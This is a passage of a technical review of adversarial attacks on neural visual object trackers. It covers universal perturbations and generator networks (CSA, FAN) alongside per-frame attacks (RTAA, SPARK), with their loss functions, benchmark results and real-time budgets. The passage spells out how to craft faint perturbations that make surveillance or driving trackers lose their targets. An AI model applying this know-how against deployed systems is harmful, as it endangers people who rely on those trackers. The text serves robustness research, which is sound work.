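# Universal perturbations and generator networks for real-time attacks on visual trackers

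## How a visual tracker works and what a real-time attack must do

Visual object tracking means following one object through a video. A person or an automatic detector marks the object with a box in the first frame, and the tracker must output a box for the same object in every later frame. The object can be anything, such as a face, a car or a dog filmed from a drone. Surveillance, autonomous driving and human-machine interaction use trackers. Most of the accurate recent trackers are neural networks.

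A small, deliberately computed change to an image's pixels, called an adversarial perturbation, can make a neural network's output badly wrong, and is often too faint for a person to notice. An attacker who wants to fool a classifier on a single photograph can compute for as long as it takes, but live video usually brings a new frame about every 33 milliseconds. Since 2020, researchers have tried two ways to meet this time limit. One is a perturbation generator, a network trained beforehand to output a perturbation in one forward pass. The other is a universal perturbation, a single stored pattern that the attacker adds unchanged to any video. Both depend on how a tracker follows its target from one frame to the next.

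### One frame through a Siamese tracker

A Siamese tracker passes two image crops through the same network and compares the results. *Fully-Convolutional Siamese Networks for Object Tracking* (Bertinetto, Valmadre and colleagues, 2016) introduced the basic loop, and *SiamRPN++* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes the version used as the example here. OpenMMLab, an open-source collection of computer-vision software, publishes an implementation, and its *Source code for mmtrack.models.sot.siamrpn* contains the loop.

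SiamRPN++ makes its template from a square crop of the first frame that contains the target and a margin of context. For a target box of width w and height h, the side of the square is the square root of (w + (w+h)/2) × (h + (w+h)/2), so a box of 50 by 50 pixels gives a crop of 100 by 100. The tracker rescales this crop to 127 by 127 to form the template. Its backbone, a ResNet-50 network, turns the template into a grid of features, of which the tracker keeps the central 7 by 7 cells. The tracker does this once and never refreshes the template, so a perturbation that gets into the template stays there for the rest of the video.

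For each later frame, the tracker cuts out a search region, a square about twice as wide (here 201 pixels) centred on the last box it predicted, and rescales it to 255 by 255 pixels. The same backbone turns this region into a 31 by 31 grid of features. In the correlation step, the tracker slides the template's features across this grid and measures, channel by channel, how well they match at each position, which produces a 25 by 25 grid. SiamRPN++ does this at three depths of the backbone and blends the three results with learned weights.

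Further layers turn the correlation result into two maps. The classification map gives each position a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the target is to be there. For each score, the regression map holds four numbers, two that shift the centre of a candidate box and two that rescale its width and height. Each position has five starting box shapes, called anchors, ranging from wide to tall, which makes 25 × 25 × 5 = 3,125 candidate boxes in each frame.

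The tracker does not simply take the candidate with the highest score, because the highest score might belong to a similar object on the far side of the crop. It first corrects the scores, as OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmtrack.models.track_heads.siamese_rpn_head* shows:

final score = (1 − λ) × p × score + λ × window

Here p is a penalty on boxes whose size or proportions differ from the last box. The window is a fixed set of values over the grid, falling from 1 at the centre to 0 at the edge. Along each axis it follows the Hanning curve, 0.5 − 0.5 cos(2πu/24), where u is the grid position from 0 to 24. OpenMMLab's *An example of SiameseRPN++* sets λ to 0.42. With the same settings, the penalty lowers the score of a candidate twice as large as the last box by only about 5 per cent, so the window is a much stronger correction than the penalty. Other implementations use slightly different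 constants. Debian's *siamrpnpp.py*, for example, uses 0.44 for the window.

The tracker takes its new centre directly from the candidate with the highest final score. It moves the width and height at most 38 per cent of the way towards that candidate's values, to keep the box from flickering. In the next frame, it cuts a search region around the new box, sets the region's size from the box's size, and repeats the process.

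### Why a small error can grow

After the first frame, the template is the tracker's only ground-truth information about the target. The position and size of the next search region depend entirely on the tracker's last output.

One step on the 25 by 25 grid is 8 pixels in the search region, or 6.3 pixels in the original frame. If the same 50-pixel target stands still and a perturbation pushes the chosen position two steps to the left in every frame, the predicted box is 13 pixels off after one frame. It still overlaps the true box by about 60 per cent, which most benchmarks would count as good tracking. But the next crop is centred 13 pixels too far left, and the next push starts from there. After three frames the target is six steps from the centre of the grid, where the window has fallen to 0.5. After six frames it is at the edge of the grid, 76 pixels from the centre in the original frame,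 where the window is 0.

By the third frame, the tracker's correction has begun to help the attacker. Suppose the true target scores 0.9 and a similar object now lies at the centre of the crop with a score of 0.6. The corrected scores are 0.58 × 0.9 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.73 for the target and 0.58 × 0.6 + 0.42 × 1 = 0.77 for the similar object, so the tracker selects the wrong object. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Motion Information for Distractor Suppression in Visual Tracking*, call this effect "winner-take-all" and found that it reduced accuracy even on ordinary video. When they added a penalty based on the target's predicted motion to the usual window, the success score of one strong tracker on the OTB-100 benchmark rose from 69.1 to 71.5.

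But the tracker can also recover from a misplaced crop. If the crop's centre holds only plain background with a score of 0.1, its corrected score is 0.48. The target's 0.73 is higher, so the next crop is back in the right place. Even at the edge of the grid, a target that scores above 0.82 would beat that background. One bad frame is therefore often harmless, and an attack must either keep the target's score down for many frames or give the tracker something else to follow.

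Size errors persist in much the same way. If a run of bad regression outputs shrinks the box from 50 to 40 pixels, the next search region shrinks from 201 to 161 pixels and the grid reaches only 60 pixels from its centre instead of 76. A moving target can then leave the search region more easily, and once it does, the tracker can find it again only by luck. *Cooling-Shrinking Attack* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2020) shows a case in which the tracker recovered only because the target happened to return to where it was lost. Trackers that search the whole frame, such as *GlobalTrack*, avoid this problem, but most search a small window.

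### Other kinds of tracker

Anchor-free trackers drop the five preset shapes. In *SiamCAR* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2020), every position on the grid directly predicts its distances to the four sides of the box, and an extra map lowers the weight of positions far from the target's centre. The rest of the loop, including the window, is the same.

Online-updating trackers, such as ATOM and DiMP, keep training a small classifier on the video as they follow the target. The classifier finds the target's rough position, and a separate module fits the box. Updating lets these trackers adapt when the target's appearance changes, which a fixed template cannot do. Li and colleagues conceded that SiamRPN++ still lost its target more often than the best updating trackers of the time. Updating could hinder an attack if the tracker learns to ignore a constant disturbance, or help it if the tracker learns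 from frames the attack has already corrupted.

Transformer trackers replace the correlation step with attention, which lets every part of the search region use information from every part of the template. TransT, the transformer tracker that Liu and colleagues improved, still crops around its last prediction and applies the window. Adaptive trackers, a newer type, select which transformer layers to run for each input to save computation.

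Many tracker designs therefore share the error-prone part of the loop but differ in their features and matching. A perturbation computed to distort one network's features may not distort another's.

### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

All the attacks in this literature need a limit on how much they change the image, since anyone can defeat a tracker by painting the frame black. The usual limit is the perturbation bound, epsilon (ε), which is the most that any pixel value may change. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, with ε = 8, a pixel of value 120 may take any value from 112 to 128. Common choices for ε are 8 and 16. Some methods, including that of Yan and colleagues, set no such cap and instead penalise the average size of the change during training. Comparing the two kinds of method requires care, because the average can be small even when a few pixels change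 a lot.

Many papers also report SSIM, the structural similarity between the clean and the altered image. For two small patches x and y it is

SSIM = (2μxμy + C1)(2σxy + C2) / ((μx² + μy² + C1)(σx² + σy² + C2))

where μ is a patch's mean brightness, σ² its variance, σxy the covariance of the two patches, and C1 and C2 small constants. The image's score is the average over all patches, and identical images score 1.

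SSIM and ε measure different things, so changes with the same ε can have very different SSIM scores. Brightening a flat grey wall by 8 everywhere leaves SSIM at about 0.998, but adding a checkerboard of +8 and −8 to the same wall lowers it to about 0.48. On strongly textured grass, the same checkerboard gives an SSIM near 0.98 because the texture masks it.

Papers also differ in what they assume about the attacker. In a white-box attack, the attacker computes the perturbation using full access to the victim tracker's weights. In a transfer attack, which papers often call "black-box", the attacker computes the perturbation on one tracker and applies it to another, unseen one. A generator trained on SiamRPN++ and used against SiamRPN++ is still white-box, even though it no longer needs the weights once the video starts.

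Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the tracker loses the object, wherever the box ends up. A targeted attack must make the box follow a path the attacker chooses, such as one that drifts steadily away from a pedestrian at walking pace. In *A Simple and Strong Baseline for Universal Targeted Attacks*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2021) consider targeted attacks both harder and more worrying, since a plausible wrong path raises less suspicion than a box that jumps about.

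The attacker almost always changes the digital image directly, after the camera captures it and before the network processes it. Depending on the method, the change goes into the template, the search region or both.

### How benchmarks score a tracker

The basic measure is overlap, which is the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It is 1 for a perfect box and 0 for a complete miss.

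The success score averages this overlap over all frames. If a tracker's overlaps in four frames are 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0, its success score is 0.45. Papers also call this score AO (average overlap) or AUC, because it equals the area under a curve that plots the share of frames above each overlap threshold. It is easy to confuse with the success *rate*, which is the share of frames above a single threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the same four frames give a success rate of 0.5, since two of the four overlaps are above it.

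Precision ignores the box's size and is the fraction of frames in which the predicted centre lies within 20 pixels of the true one. Centre errors of 4, 12, 25 and 90 pixels give a precision of 0.5. The fixed 20-pixel threshold is loose for small targets, such as those in drone footage. A box that misses a 15-pixel car by 18 pixels does not touch it but still counts as precise. Some benchmarks therefore add a normalised precision that divides the error by the target's size.

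On most benchmarks the tracker starts once and is never reset. If it follows a target with an overlap of 0.7 for 39 frames of a 100-frame video and then loses it for good, its success score is 39 × 0.7 / 100 = 0.27. The VOT challenge, a yearly competition, instead used re-initialisation for much of this period. In OpenMMLab's version, an overlap of zero at frame 40 counts as one failure, the next four frames do not count, and the tracker restarts at frame 45 from the true box with a new template. VOT then reports accuracy, which is the average overlap while the tracker is on target, and robustness, which in the 2018 edition is a failure rate, so lower is better. The same tracker could fail repeatedly and still have an accuracy of 0.7.

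Expected average overlap (EAO) combines the two. It estimates the average overlap a tracker would reach on a video of typical length if nobody restarted it. For example, suppose a tracker runs on two stretches of video, each four frames long. Its overlap is 0.8 in every frame of the first stretch. In the second, it is 0.6 for two frames, then the tracker fails and the last two frames count as zero. The average across both stretches is 0.70 over the first two frames, 0.60 over the first three, and 0.55 over all four. If typical videos were two to four frames long, EAO would be the mean of these three averages, 0.62. Accuracy, measured over only the six tracked frames, would be 0.73.

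EAO is therefore far more sensitive than accuracy to an attack that makes a tracker lose its target. Yan and colleagues' attack on the search regions cut SiamRPN++'s accuracy on VOT2018 by about a fifth and its EAO by more than four fifths. A drop in EAO can't be compared directly with a drop in success score to judge damage, even for the same attack on the same tracker.

The benchmarks also differ in difficulty. The scores of SiamRPN++ without any attack, which come from Li and colleagues' own paper except for the precision (Yan and colleagues) and the GOT-10k figure (Guo and colleagues), give a baseline:

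| Benchmark | Videos | SiamRPN++, no attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OTB100 (also OTB2015) | 100 | success 0.696, precision 0.914 |
| VOT2018 | 60 | EAO 0.414 |
| LaSOT | 1,400 long videos, 280 of them for testing | success 0.496 |
| GOT-10k | more than 10,000 short clips | AO 0.517 |
| UAV123 | 123 drone videos, 915 frames on average | success 0.613 |

An attack that lowers the tracker's success score to 0.35 has cut that score by half on OTB100 but by less than a third on LaSOT.

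### The time budget

At 30 frames a second a new frame arrives every 1000/30 ≈ 33 milliseconds, and tracker and attack have to share that time if they run one after the other on the same processor. If the tracker alone manages f frames a second and the attack adds a milliseconds per frame, the combined rate is

f′ = 1000 / (1000/f + a)

SiamRPN++ ran at 35 frames a second on a desktop graphics card, or 28.6 ms per frame. With a camera recording 30 frames a second, that leaves less than 5 ms for an attack. A 10 ms attack slows the system to about 26 frames a second, so it falls behind the camera. The older, lighter tracker that Li, Yan and colleagues (2018) describe in *High Performance Visual Tracking With Siamese Region Proposal Network* runs at 160 frames a second, or 6.25 ms per frame. The same attack slows it to about 62 frames a second, which is a much larger share of its speed, but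 it still keeps up comfortably. Whether an attack runs in real time therefore depends on the tracker and the hardware as much as on the attack.

An attacker with a separate processor can avoid slowing the tracker down, but the perturbed frame then reaches the tracker late. If the tracker falls behind and processes only every second frame, the target moves twice as far between crops and is more likely to leave the search region. Ordinary benchmarks don't measure these effects because they process the next frame only after the current one is finished, so an attack that takes a full second per frame is not penalized relative to one that takes a millisecond.

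Attacks on trackers fall into three groups by how much computation they need. The speeds below are rough estimates, calculated from the formula for a tracker that runs at 35 frames a second without an attack. The first row assumes that a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass.

| Attack | Work before the video | Work per frame | Combined speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per-frame optimised attack | none | ten gradient steps, each forwards and backwards through the tracker | about 1 frame a second |
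| Perturbation generator | training a network on many videos | one forward pass, assumed here to take 10 ms | about 26 frames a second |
| Universal perturbation | computing one pattern on many videos | one addition per pixel value | practically 35 frames a second |

The 10 ms in the middle row is a plausible order of magnitude, since Yan and colleagues report under 9 ms per search region on a desktop graphics card. Applying a universal perturbation takes about 195,000 additions (255 × 255 × 3) per search region, which is negligible beside the billions of multiplications in a ResNet-50. Attacks on the template alone add less computing time than the table suggests, because they run once per video.

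The attacker gains speed by using less information about the current frame. An attack optimised for each frame measures its effect on the tracker at every gradient step and adjusts the perturbation. A generator takes the current crop as input but gets no feedback on whether its output worked. A universal perturbation uses neither the crop nor feedback. Even an attack that only adds a fixed pattern must put it in the right place. If the method perturbs the search region, the attacker needs the box the tracker has just predicted, because that box determines where the tracker will crop next.

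## 2017 to 2020: perturbations optimised frame by frame, and early doubts about universal ones

Universal perturbations come from research on image classifiers, networks that give each photograph one label from a fixed list. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016), presented at a vision conference in 2017, showed that one faint pattern could change the label of most photographs. The first strong attacks on trackers instead computed a new perturbation for each frame or each video. Some of the researchers behind these attacks doubted that a universal pattern would work on a tracker at all.

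### One pattern for most photographs

Let k(x) be the label that a classifier gives to image x. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for a single pattern v that meets two conditions:

‖v‖ ≤ ξ

P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

The first condition keeps the pattern small. If its size is measured as the largest change to any pixel value, ξ equals the perturbation bound ε. They set ξ to 10, which *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) lists as a popular choice in later work. The second condition requires the pattern to change the label of at least a fraction 1 − δ of natural images, so δ = 0.2 means at least 80 per cent.

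The algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of training images one by one. If v already changes an image's label, the algorithm moves on to the next image. If not, it computes the smallest extra change that would give the image, with v added, a different label, and adds that change to v. It then trims v back to the bound. For example, if the bound is 10, a pixel value of v that stands at +7 and needs another +6 stops at +10. A change made for one image can stop v from fooling an earlier one, so the algorithm repeatedly goes through the set until v fools the required share of the images.

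The pattern computed from 10,000 training images with a bound of 10 changed the labels of 77.8 to 93.7 per cent of 50,000 new images, depending on which of six networks it was computed for. A pattern computed from only 500 training images, fewer than the 1,000 labels, still fooled one of the networks on more than 30 per cent of new images.

This was surprising because earlier methods computed each perturbation for one image, and there was no obvious reason why the smallest change that moved one photograph across the classifier's decision boundary should work on another. If the boundaries near different images had unrelated orientations, the best shared pattern would have to be about as large as random noise that fools the classifier. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put the length of such noise at about 20,000, measured over all pixel values together. Their pattern had a length of 2,000 and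 fooled one network on 85 per cent of images, while random noise of that length fooled it on 10 per cent.

They concluded that the boundaries near different images have a lot in common. When they collected the shortest directions across the boundary for many images, most lay close to a small set of shared directions. A random mixture of the 100 most important shared directions fooled the network on nearly 38 per cent of new images. The universal patterns also tended to push images towards a few "dominant" labels. They suspected that these labels take up large regions of the space of images.

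### Three attacks optimised against the tracker

Jia, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Tracking against Adversarial Attacks*, perturb the search region of every frame. Later papers call their attack RTAA. It treats the tracker's previous box as correct and labels each candidate box as target or background by its overlap with that box. It then makes a false set of labels by swapping target and background, and by shifting and rescaling the correct box at random. The attack compares how well the tracker's output fits the two sets:

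L = [Lc(correct) − Lc(false)] + λ × [Lr(correct) − Lr(false)]

Lc and Lr are the tracker's own classification and regression losses. They are low when the tracker's output matches the labels, so raising L moves the output towards the false labels. The paper describes the attack as minimising L, but its update rule raises L, as the attack requires. In each of M steps, the attack computes the gradient of L and changes every pixel value by ε/M in the direction of the gradient's sign, with ε = 10.

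The attack starts each new frame with the previous frame's perturbation already added. Neighbouring frames look alike, so this is a good starting point, and it did more damage than attacking each frame from scratch. But the M steps alone can use up the whole bound. With the carried-over perturbation, they could change a pixel value by 20, and the published algorithm has no clipping step to prevent this.

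SPARK, which Guo, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *SPARK*, first described a year earlier, also builds on past perturbations but tries to add as little as possible. For an untargeted attack it minimises

f = (score of the box the tracker would choose on the clean frame) − (highest score among boxes that do not overlap it)

Once f is below zero, a box that misses the target has the highest score. For a targeted attack, the second term is the highest score among boxes centred on the point the attacker has chosen. The perturbation in frame t is the previous one plus an increment, E(t) = E(t−1) + e(t), and a penalty on recent increments pushes most of their entries towards zero. SPARK takes ten gradient steps at the start of every block of 30 frames and two in each frame after that. It averaged about 62 ms a frame, which was still too slow for live video.

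In 2020, Chen, Yan and colleagues presented an attack that perturbs only the template in *One-shot Adversarial Attacks on Visual Tracking with Dual Attention*. They optimised the template once, before tracking starts, with up to 100 gradient steps and a perturbation bound of 16. To imitate tracking, they cut a search region from the first frame and ranked all its candidate boxes by score. The first part of their objective lowered the scores of the top 45 boxes and raised those of the boxes ranked 90 to 135. Raising only the second-ranked box's score would achieve little because many of the top boxes lie on the target, and raising the scores of the farthest boxes would also work poorly because the window suppresses them. The second part pushed the template's features as far as possible from their clean values. Extra weights concentrated the attack on particular boxes and feature channels.

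The table shows what each attack did to trackers on OTB100.

| Attack | What it changes | Tracker | Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTAA | every search region | DaSiamRPN | success | 0.655 | 0.050 |
| RTAA | every search region | RT-MDNet (online-updating) | success | 0.643 | 0.131 |
| SPARK | every search region | SiamRPN++ with AlexNet | precision | 0.853 | 0.064 |
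| SPARK | every search region | SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50 | precision | 0.878 | 0.580 |
| One-shot | template only | SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50 | precision | 0.914 | 0.337 |
| One-shot | template only | SiamMask | precision | 0.837 | 0.650 |

RTAA's 0.050 is the most striking result, though what it measures is uncertain. Jia and colleagues call it a success score, but Li and colleagues, in their 2021 paper on universal targeted attacks, list it as precision, down from 0.880 before the attack. On either measure, the tracker lost its target almost completely. On the drone videos of UAV123, RTAA cut DaSiamRPN's success score by 95.6 per cent. On VOT2018 it lowered EAO from 0.380 to 0.097, but random noise of the same size lowered it to 0.223, so the gradient steps account for only part of that fall.

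SPARK's effectiveness depended heavily on the tracker's backbone. It brought the small AlexNet version's precision close to zero but left the ResNet-50 version with about two thirds of its precision. In targeted attacks, the predicted centre was within 20 pixels of the chosen path in 74.6 per cent of frames with AlexNet and 23.8 per cent with ResNet-50. Guo and colleagues also found that the perturbations transferred poorly between backbones. Those computed on AlexNet lowered the ResNet-50 version's precision by only 7.5 points.

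On SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50, the one-shot attack did more damage than SPARK, although it computed only one perturbation per video. The comparison is rough because the one-shot attack could change a template pixel value by up to 16, while SPARK's average change was 1.67. Still, optimising every frame does not guarantee the strongest attack. An attack that needs less computation and beats SPARK on this tracker may therefore still fall short of the best that optimisation can do.

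These experiments also suggest that online updating does little to protect a tracker. RT-MDNet held up somewhat better than DaSiamRPN against RTAA, but Jia and colleagues attribute this to its having no regression branch to attack. Guo and colleagues added an updating mechanism to their SiamRPN++ trackers and attacked them with perturbations computed on the versions without it. The ResNet-50 version lost 37.1 points of precision, compared with 29.8 without updating, and the AlexNet version lost about the same with or without it. Guo and colleagues think the trackers had learned from corrupted frames.

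### Why a universal perturbation seemed unlikely to work

In the introduction to *SPARK*, Guo and colleagues wrote that they expected a universal perturbation to be ineffective in many cases, because the object in the template differs from video to video. The correct label for a photograph depends only on the photograph, but the correct answer for a tracker also depends on the template. If a frame shows two cyclists, a pattern that hides the one on the left is useless against a tracker that follows the other.

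The closest they came to testing a universal perturbation was checking whether a perturbation computed for one frame still works on the frames after it. In a targeted attack on the AlexNet tracker, ten gradient steps on every frame succeeded in 69.6 per cent of frames. When they attacked a random tenth of the frames and reused each perturbation until the next attack, success fell to 17.8 per cent. Attacking every tenth frame gave 53.7 per cent, which they took as a sign that perturbations carry over between neighbouring frames. But they report an average of 4.6 gradient steps per frame for that variant, when ten steps on every tenth frame should average one. The 53.7 per cent may therefore come more from extra computation than from reuse.

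Even the clear fall to 17.8 per cent is weak evidence against universal perturbations, because each perturbation tested was fitted to a single frame. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already found that a perturbation fitted to one photograph fools a classifier on far fewer other photographs than a universal one of the same size. Their algorithm worked because it optimised one pattern over thousands of images, which nobody had yet tried on a tracker.

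Another SPARK result, however, suggests that the attacker need not know the exact template. Guo and colleagues ran the attack without access to the template, instead using an object detector to pick the object nearest the centre of the first frame. The untargeted attack still reduced the AlexNet tracker's precision by 71.0 points, compared with 78.9 with the template. The targeted attack weakened more, with success falling from 74.6 to 50.6 per cent. The evidence is only suggestive, because the paper does not report how often the detector picked the true target.

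The tracker's design also weakens the objection. The search region is centred on the last predicted box, so the target, whatever it is, usually lies near the middle of the crop. Lowering the scores there is much the same task in every video, and the two cyclists are rarely both near the middle.

Chen and colleagues went further than Guo and colleagues. They considered it impossible to prepare general perturbations for a class of objects, or to train something beforehand that would produce them, because nobody knows in advance what kind of object a tracker will follow. This would rule out perturbation generators as well as universal perturbations. They offered no experiment in support, and part of their own attack makes the claim look too strong. One of its objectives only pushes the template's features away from their clean values, without using the object's category. Used alone, this objective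 lowered SiamRPN++'s success score on OTB100 from 0.696 to 0.277, close to the full attack's 0.252. However, they optimised the perturbation separately for each template, so it remained unclear whether one perturbation could do the same for many templates.

In 2021, Li and colleagues gave one further reason why nobody had yet attacked Siamese trackers with universal perturbations: most such perturbations were designed for networks that take a single image, not two. A pattern added to the search region has to work with any template. In their own experiments, however, this did not prevent an untargeted attack. As a baseline, they added one universal pattern to the whole search region of SiamFC++, an anchor-free Siamese tracker. Its average overlap on the GOT-10k validation videos fell from 0.760 to 0.09, lower than the 0.15 they reached with their own method. The pattern was visible, though.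 They describe it as about as translucent as their own perturbations, which they concede could arouse suspicion.

Their other reason was that a useful attack on a tracker must steer the box along a chosen path, whereas a universal perturbation for a classifier only has to flip a label. A fixed pattern over the whole search region is trained to push the prediction towards one place in the crop, so it cannot follow a path that turns. Li and colleagues cite an earlier paper for this limit and report no targeted score for their baseline, so the doubt rests more on reasoning than on measurement. The reasoning is still hard to refute, because better training cannot make an unchanging pattern encode a path the attacker has not yet chosen. To steer the box, the attacker has to change something from frame to frame, even if only the pattern's position.

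## 2020: networks trained to generate a perturbation for each frame

In 2020, two other groups trained attacks before the video starts, which Chen, Yan and colleagues had called impossible that same year. Yan and colleagues built the Cooling-Shrinking Attack (CSA) to attack SiamRPN++. Liang, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks for Visual Object Tracking*, built the Fast Attack Network (FAN) to attack SiamFC, the early Siamese tracker of Bertinetto and colleagues.

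Both attacks adapt the idea behind AdvGAN, a 2018 image-classification method that trains a network to turn an image into a perturbation. Training adjusts the network's weights over a large collection of crops until its perturbations work on most of the crops. After training, both attacks perturb a new frame in about 10 milliseconds or less.

### How CSA trains its generator

CSA's generator is a U-Net, a network that repeatedly halves an image's resolution and then restores it to full size, carrying fine detail from the first stage to the second. The repeated halving works cleanly only if the image's side is a power of two, so CSA pads the template from 127 to 128 pixels. It stretches the search region from 255 to 512 pixels and shrinks the result back afterwards. The 512-pixel size is a compromise, because trackers built for long videos sometimes switch to search regions of 831 pixels.

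Yan and colleagues trained one generator for templates and another for search regions. They used every tenth frame of the GOT-10k training videos, which cover more than 500 object classes. They cut each search region around the target's true position in the preceding frame, as an error-free tracker would. The search-region generator therefore trained on crops with the target near the centre, not on the badly misplaced crops that a successful attack produces later in a video.

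Each training step uses one template and up to 15 search regions from the same video. For the search-region generator, it runs as follows:

1. The clean template and search regions pass through SiamRPN++. Wherever the resulting classification map gives the target a probability above a preset threshold, CSA marks the position in a mask.
2. The generator produces a perturbation for each search region, and CSA adds it.
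3. The perturbed search regions pass through the same tracker with the clean template, which gives a second classification map and a regression map.
4. CSA computes a loss from these maps at the marked positions. The gradient runs back through the tracker into the generator, but only the generator's weights change. The tracker is frozen.

The loss has three parts:

L = 0.1 × L_cool + 1 × L_shrink + 500 × L2

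L_cool = average of max(f⁺ − f⁻, −5)

L_shrink = average of max(Rw, −5) + average of max(Rh, −5)

Here f⁺ and f⁻ are the tracker's scores for "target" and "background" at a marked position, before it converts them to probabilities. Rw and Rh are the regression values for the box's width and height. L2 measures the size of the perturbation as the distance between the clean and perturbed search regions.

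Suppose the clean scores at one marked position are 3 for target and −1 for background. The difference of 4 corresponds to a target probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁴) = 0.98. A half-trained generator might reduce the difference to 2, which still gives a probability of 0.88. A difference of −3 gives 0.05, and −5 gives 0.007. If the difference falls below −5, the cooling loss stays at −5. Without this margin, the generator could keep lowering its loss by strengthening the perturbation long after the target had disappeared from the map.

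The shrinking loss works on the box at the same position. SiamRPN++ multiplies the anchor's width by e^Rw, so an Rw of 0 leaves a 64-pixel anchor unchanged and an Rw of −0.5 reduces it to 39 pixels. Since the tracker moves its box at most 38 per cent of the way to the new size, a 64-pixel-wide box shrinks to about 54 pixels, and the next search region shrinks with it.

The weights set the balance between the two aims. Lowering the score difference from 4 to −3, which nearly erases the target, reduces the weighted loss by 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. Lowering both Rw and Rh from 0 to −0.5 reduces it by 1. The loss therefore favors shrinking the box first if the generator can't easily do both.

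Nakka and Salzmann (2020), in *Temporally-Transferable Perturbations*, reuse this loss but write the cooling part with probabilities instead of the original's raw scores. The difference between two probabilities can't fall below −1, so a margin of −5 would never take effect.

### What CSA did to SiamRPN++

The table gives SiamRPN++'s scores with and without CSA.

| CSA changes | OTB100 success | OTB100 precision | VOT2018 failure rate | VOT2018 EAO | LaSOT success |
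| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | 0.696 | 0.914 | 0.234 | 0.414 | 0.496 |
| template only | 0.527 | 0.713 | 1.147 | 0.123 | 0.393 |
| search regions | 0.349 | 0.491 | 2.074 | 0.073 | 0.180 |
| both | 0.324 | 0.471 | 2.013 | 0.073 | 0.168 |

Attacking the search regions halved the success score on OTB100 and cut it by almost two thirds on LaSOT. The drop was probably larger on LaSOT because its videos are much longer, so a tracker that loses its target early scores poorly on more frames.

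The template attack was much weaker. On LaSOT, it lowered SiamRPN++'s score to that of MDNet, an older tracker that scores 0.397 without any attack. It looks far more damaging on VOT2018, partly because the tracker restarts after each failure with a new template, which CSA perturbs again. Attacking both inputs was little more effective than attacking the search regions alone. However, Yan and colleagues used the search-region generator for both inputs in this test, instead of combining it with their template generator.

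Nakka and Salzmann independently replicated CSA on SiamRPN++ with a hard cap on the perturbation, which the original lacks. With a bound of 8, tracking success on OTB100 fell to 0.348 when they attacked the search regions and 0.331 when they attacked both the template and the search regions, almost exactly the original figures. Raising the bound to 16 did not make these attacks stronger (0.371 and 0.347). The L2 penalty during training seems to limit the size of CSA's perturbations more than any cap does. The template-only attack was weaker than in the original, with success at 0.608 for a bound of 8 and 0.590 for a bound of 16.

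Any heavy disturbance hurts a tracker, so a fall in tracking scores alone does not show that an attack is clever. Yan and colleagues therefore compared CSA with two kinds of random noise applied to the search regions. Gaussian noise shifts every pixel value by a random amount, and impulse noise replaces a random share of the pixels.

| Disturbance | Average change per pixel value (example image) | OTB100 success | VOT2018 EAO |
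| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0.696 | 0.414 |
| weaker Gaussian | 19.76 | 0.553 | 0.170 |
| strong Gaussian | 37.47 | 0.389 | 0.108 |
| impulse, 20 per cent | 25.61 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
| CSA | 0.98 | 0.349 | 0.073 |

Strong noise did nearly as much damage as CSA, especially on VOT2018, but it changed pixel values by 26 to 38 times as much on average and would be obvious to anyone looking at the image. The main benefit of training is therefore that the perturbation is harder to see. Noise of the same size as CSA's perturbation would make the comparison cleaner, but the paper doesn't include this test.

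CSA's perturbation falls mainly on the target and leaves the rest of the search region almost untouched. In one attacked video, the tracker's box shrank while the car it was following grew larger. In another, of a sprint race, the tracker mistook other objects for the target.

### When shrinking the box helps

Yan and colleagues also trained each generator without the shrinking loss. Lower success scores mean a stronger attack.

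| CSA changes | OTB100, cooling only | OTB100, cooling and shrinking | LaSOT, cooling only | LaSOT, cooling and shrinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| search regions | 0.506 | 0.349 | 0.334 | 0.180 |
| both | 0.504 | 0.324 | 0.343 | 0.168 |
| template only | 0.527 | 0.578 | 0.393 | 0.441 |

When the attack perturbs search regions, the shrinking loss accounts for close to half of the damage. The cooling loss alone is only slightly more effective than the template attack on OTB100. This fits how the tracker works, since size errors carry over to later frames more readily than a lowered score does.

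On the template, the shrinking loss made the attack worse, and the template results in the first table come from the generator trained without it. Yan and colleagues explain that one small change to the template has to mislead the tracker in every later frame. Training the generator to balance cooling against the L2 penalty is already difficult, and a third aim makes it harder. The weights may add to the problem because they favor shrinking so heavily. Nobody has reported a test with a smaller weight on the shrinking loss for the template, so the setting may be at fault rather than the loss itself. The harm from the shrinking loss may also explain why Nakka and Salzmann's template scores of about 0.6 are closer to the 0.578 in this table than to the 0.527.

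An experiment by Nakka and Salzmann helps to separate two possible causes. Their generator sees only the template, but they add its output to the search regions. On OTB100, the attack reduced success to 0.588 with the cooling loss alone, 0.506 with the shrinking loss alone, and 0.387 with both. So the shrinking loss can help a generator that never sees the search region, as long as the perturbation is added to that region. On VOT2018, adding the shrinking loss to the cooling loss gave no advantage, with an EAO of 0.088 for cooling alone and 0.095 for both.

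### FAN moves the peak

SiamFC, the tracker that FAN attacks, produces a single map of scores, applies the window, and moves its box to the highest score. It has no regression map, so CSA's shrinking loss could not be applied to it. FAN's untargeted attack is instead designed to create a new peak away from the centre of the search region, and relies on small errors accumulating.

FAN's drift loss divides the score map into a central area, where the target should be, and everything outside it. If s is the score at a position, the first component is

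L_score = (lowest value of log(1 + e⁻ˢ) in the centre) − (highest value of log(1 + eˢ) outside)

Suppose the highest score in the centre is 4 and the highest outside is 1. The loss is 0.02 − 1.31 = −1.30, rounded. If the generator reverses the two scores, as intended, the loss falls to 0.31 − 4.02 = −3.70. But if it raises the outer peak to 4 and leaves the central one at 4, the loss falls further, to −4.00. As printed, the formula therefore rewards new peaks outside the centre but does not reward removing the old one. Liang and colleagues show score maps consistent with this, in which high scores under attack spread in scattered patches over a large part of the map.

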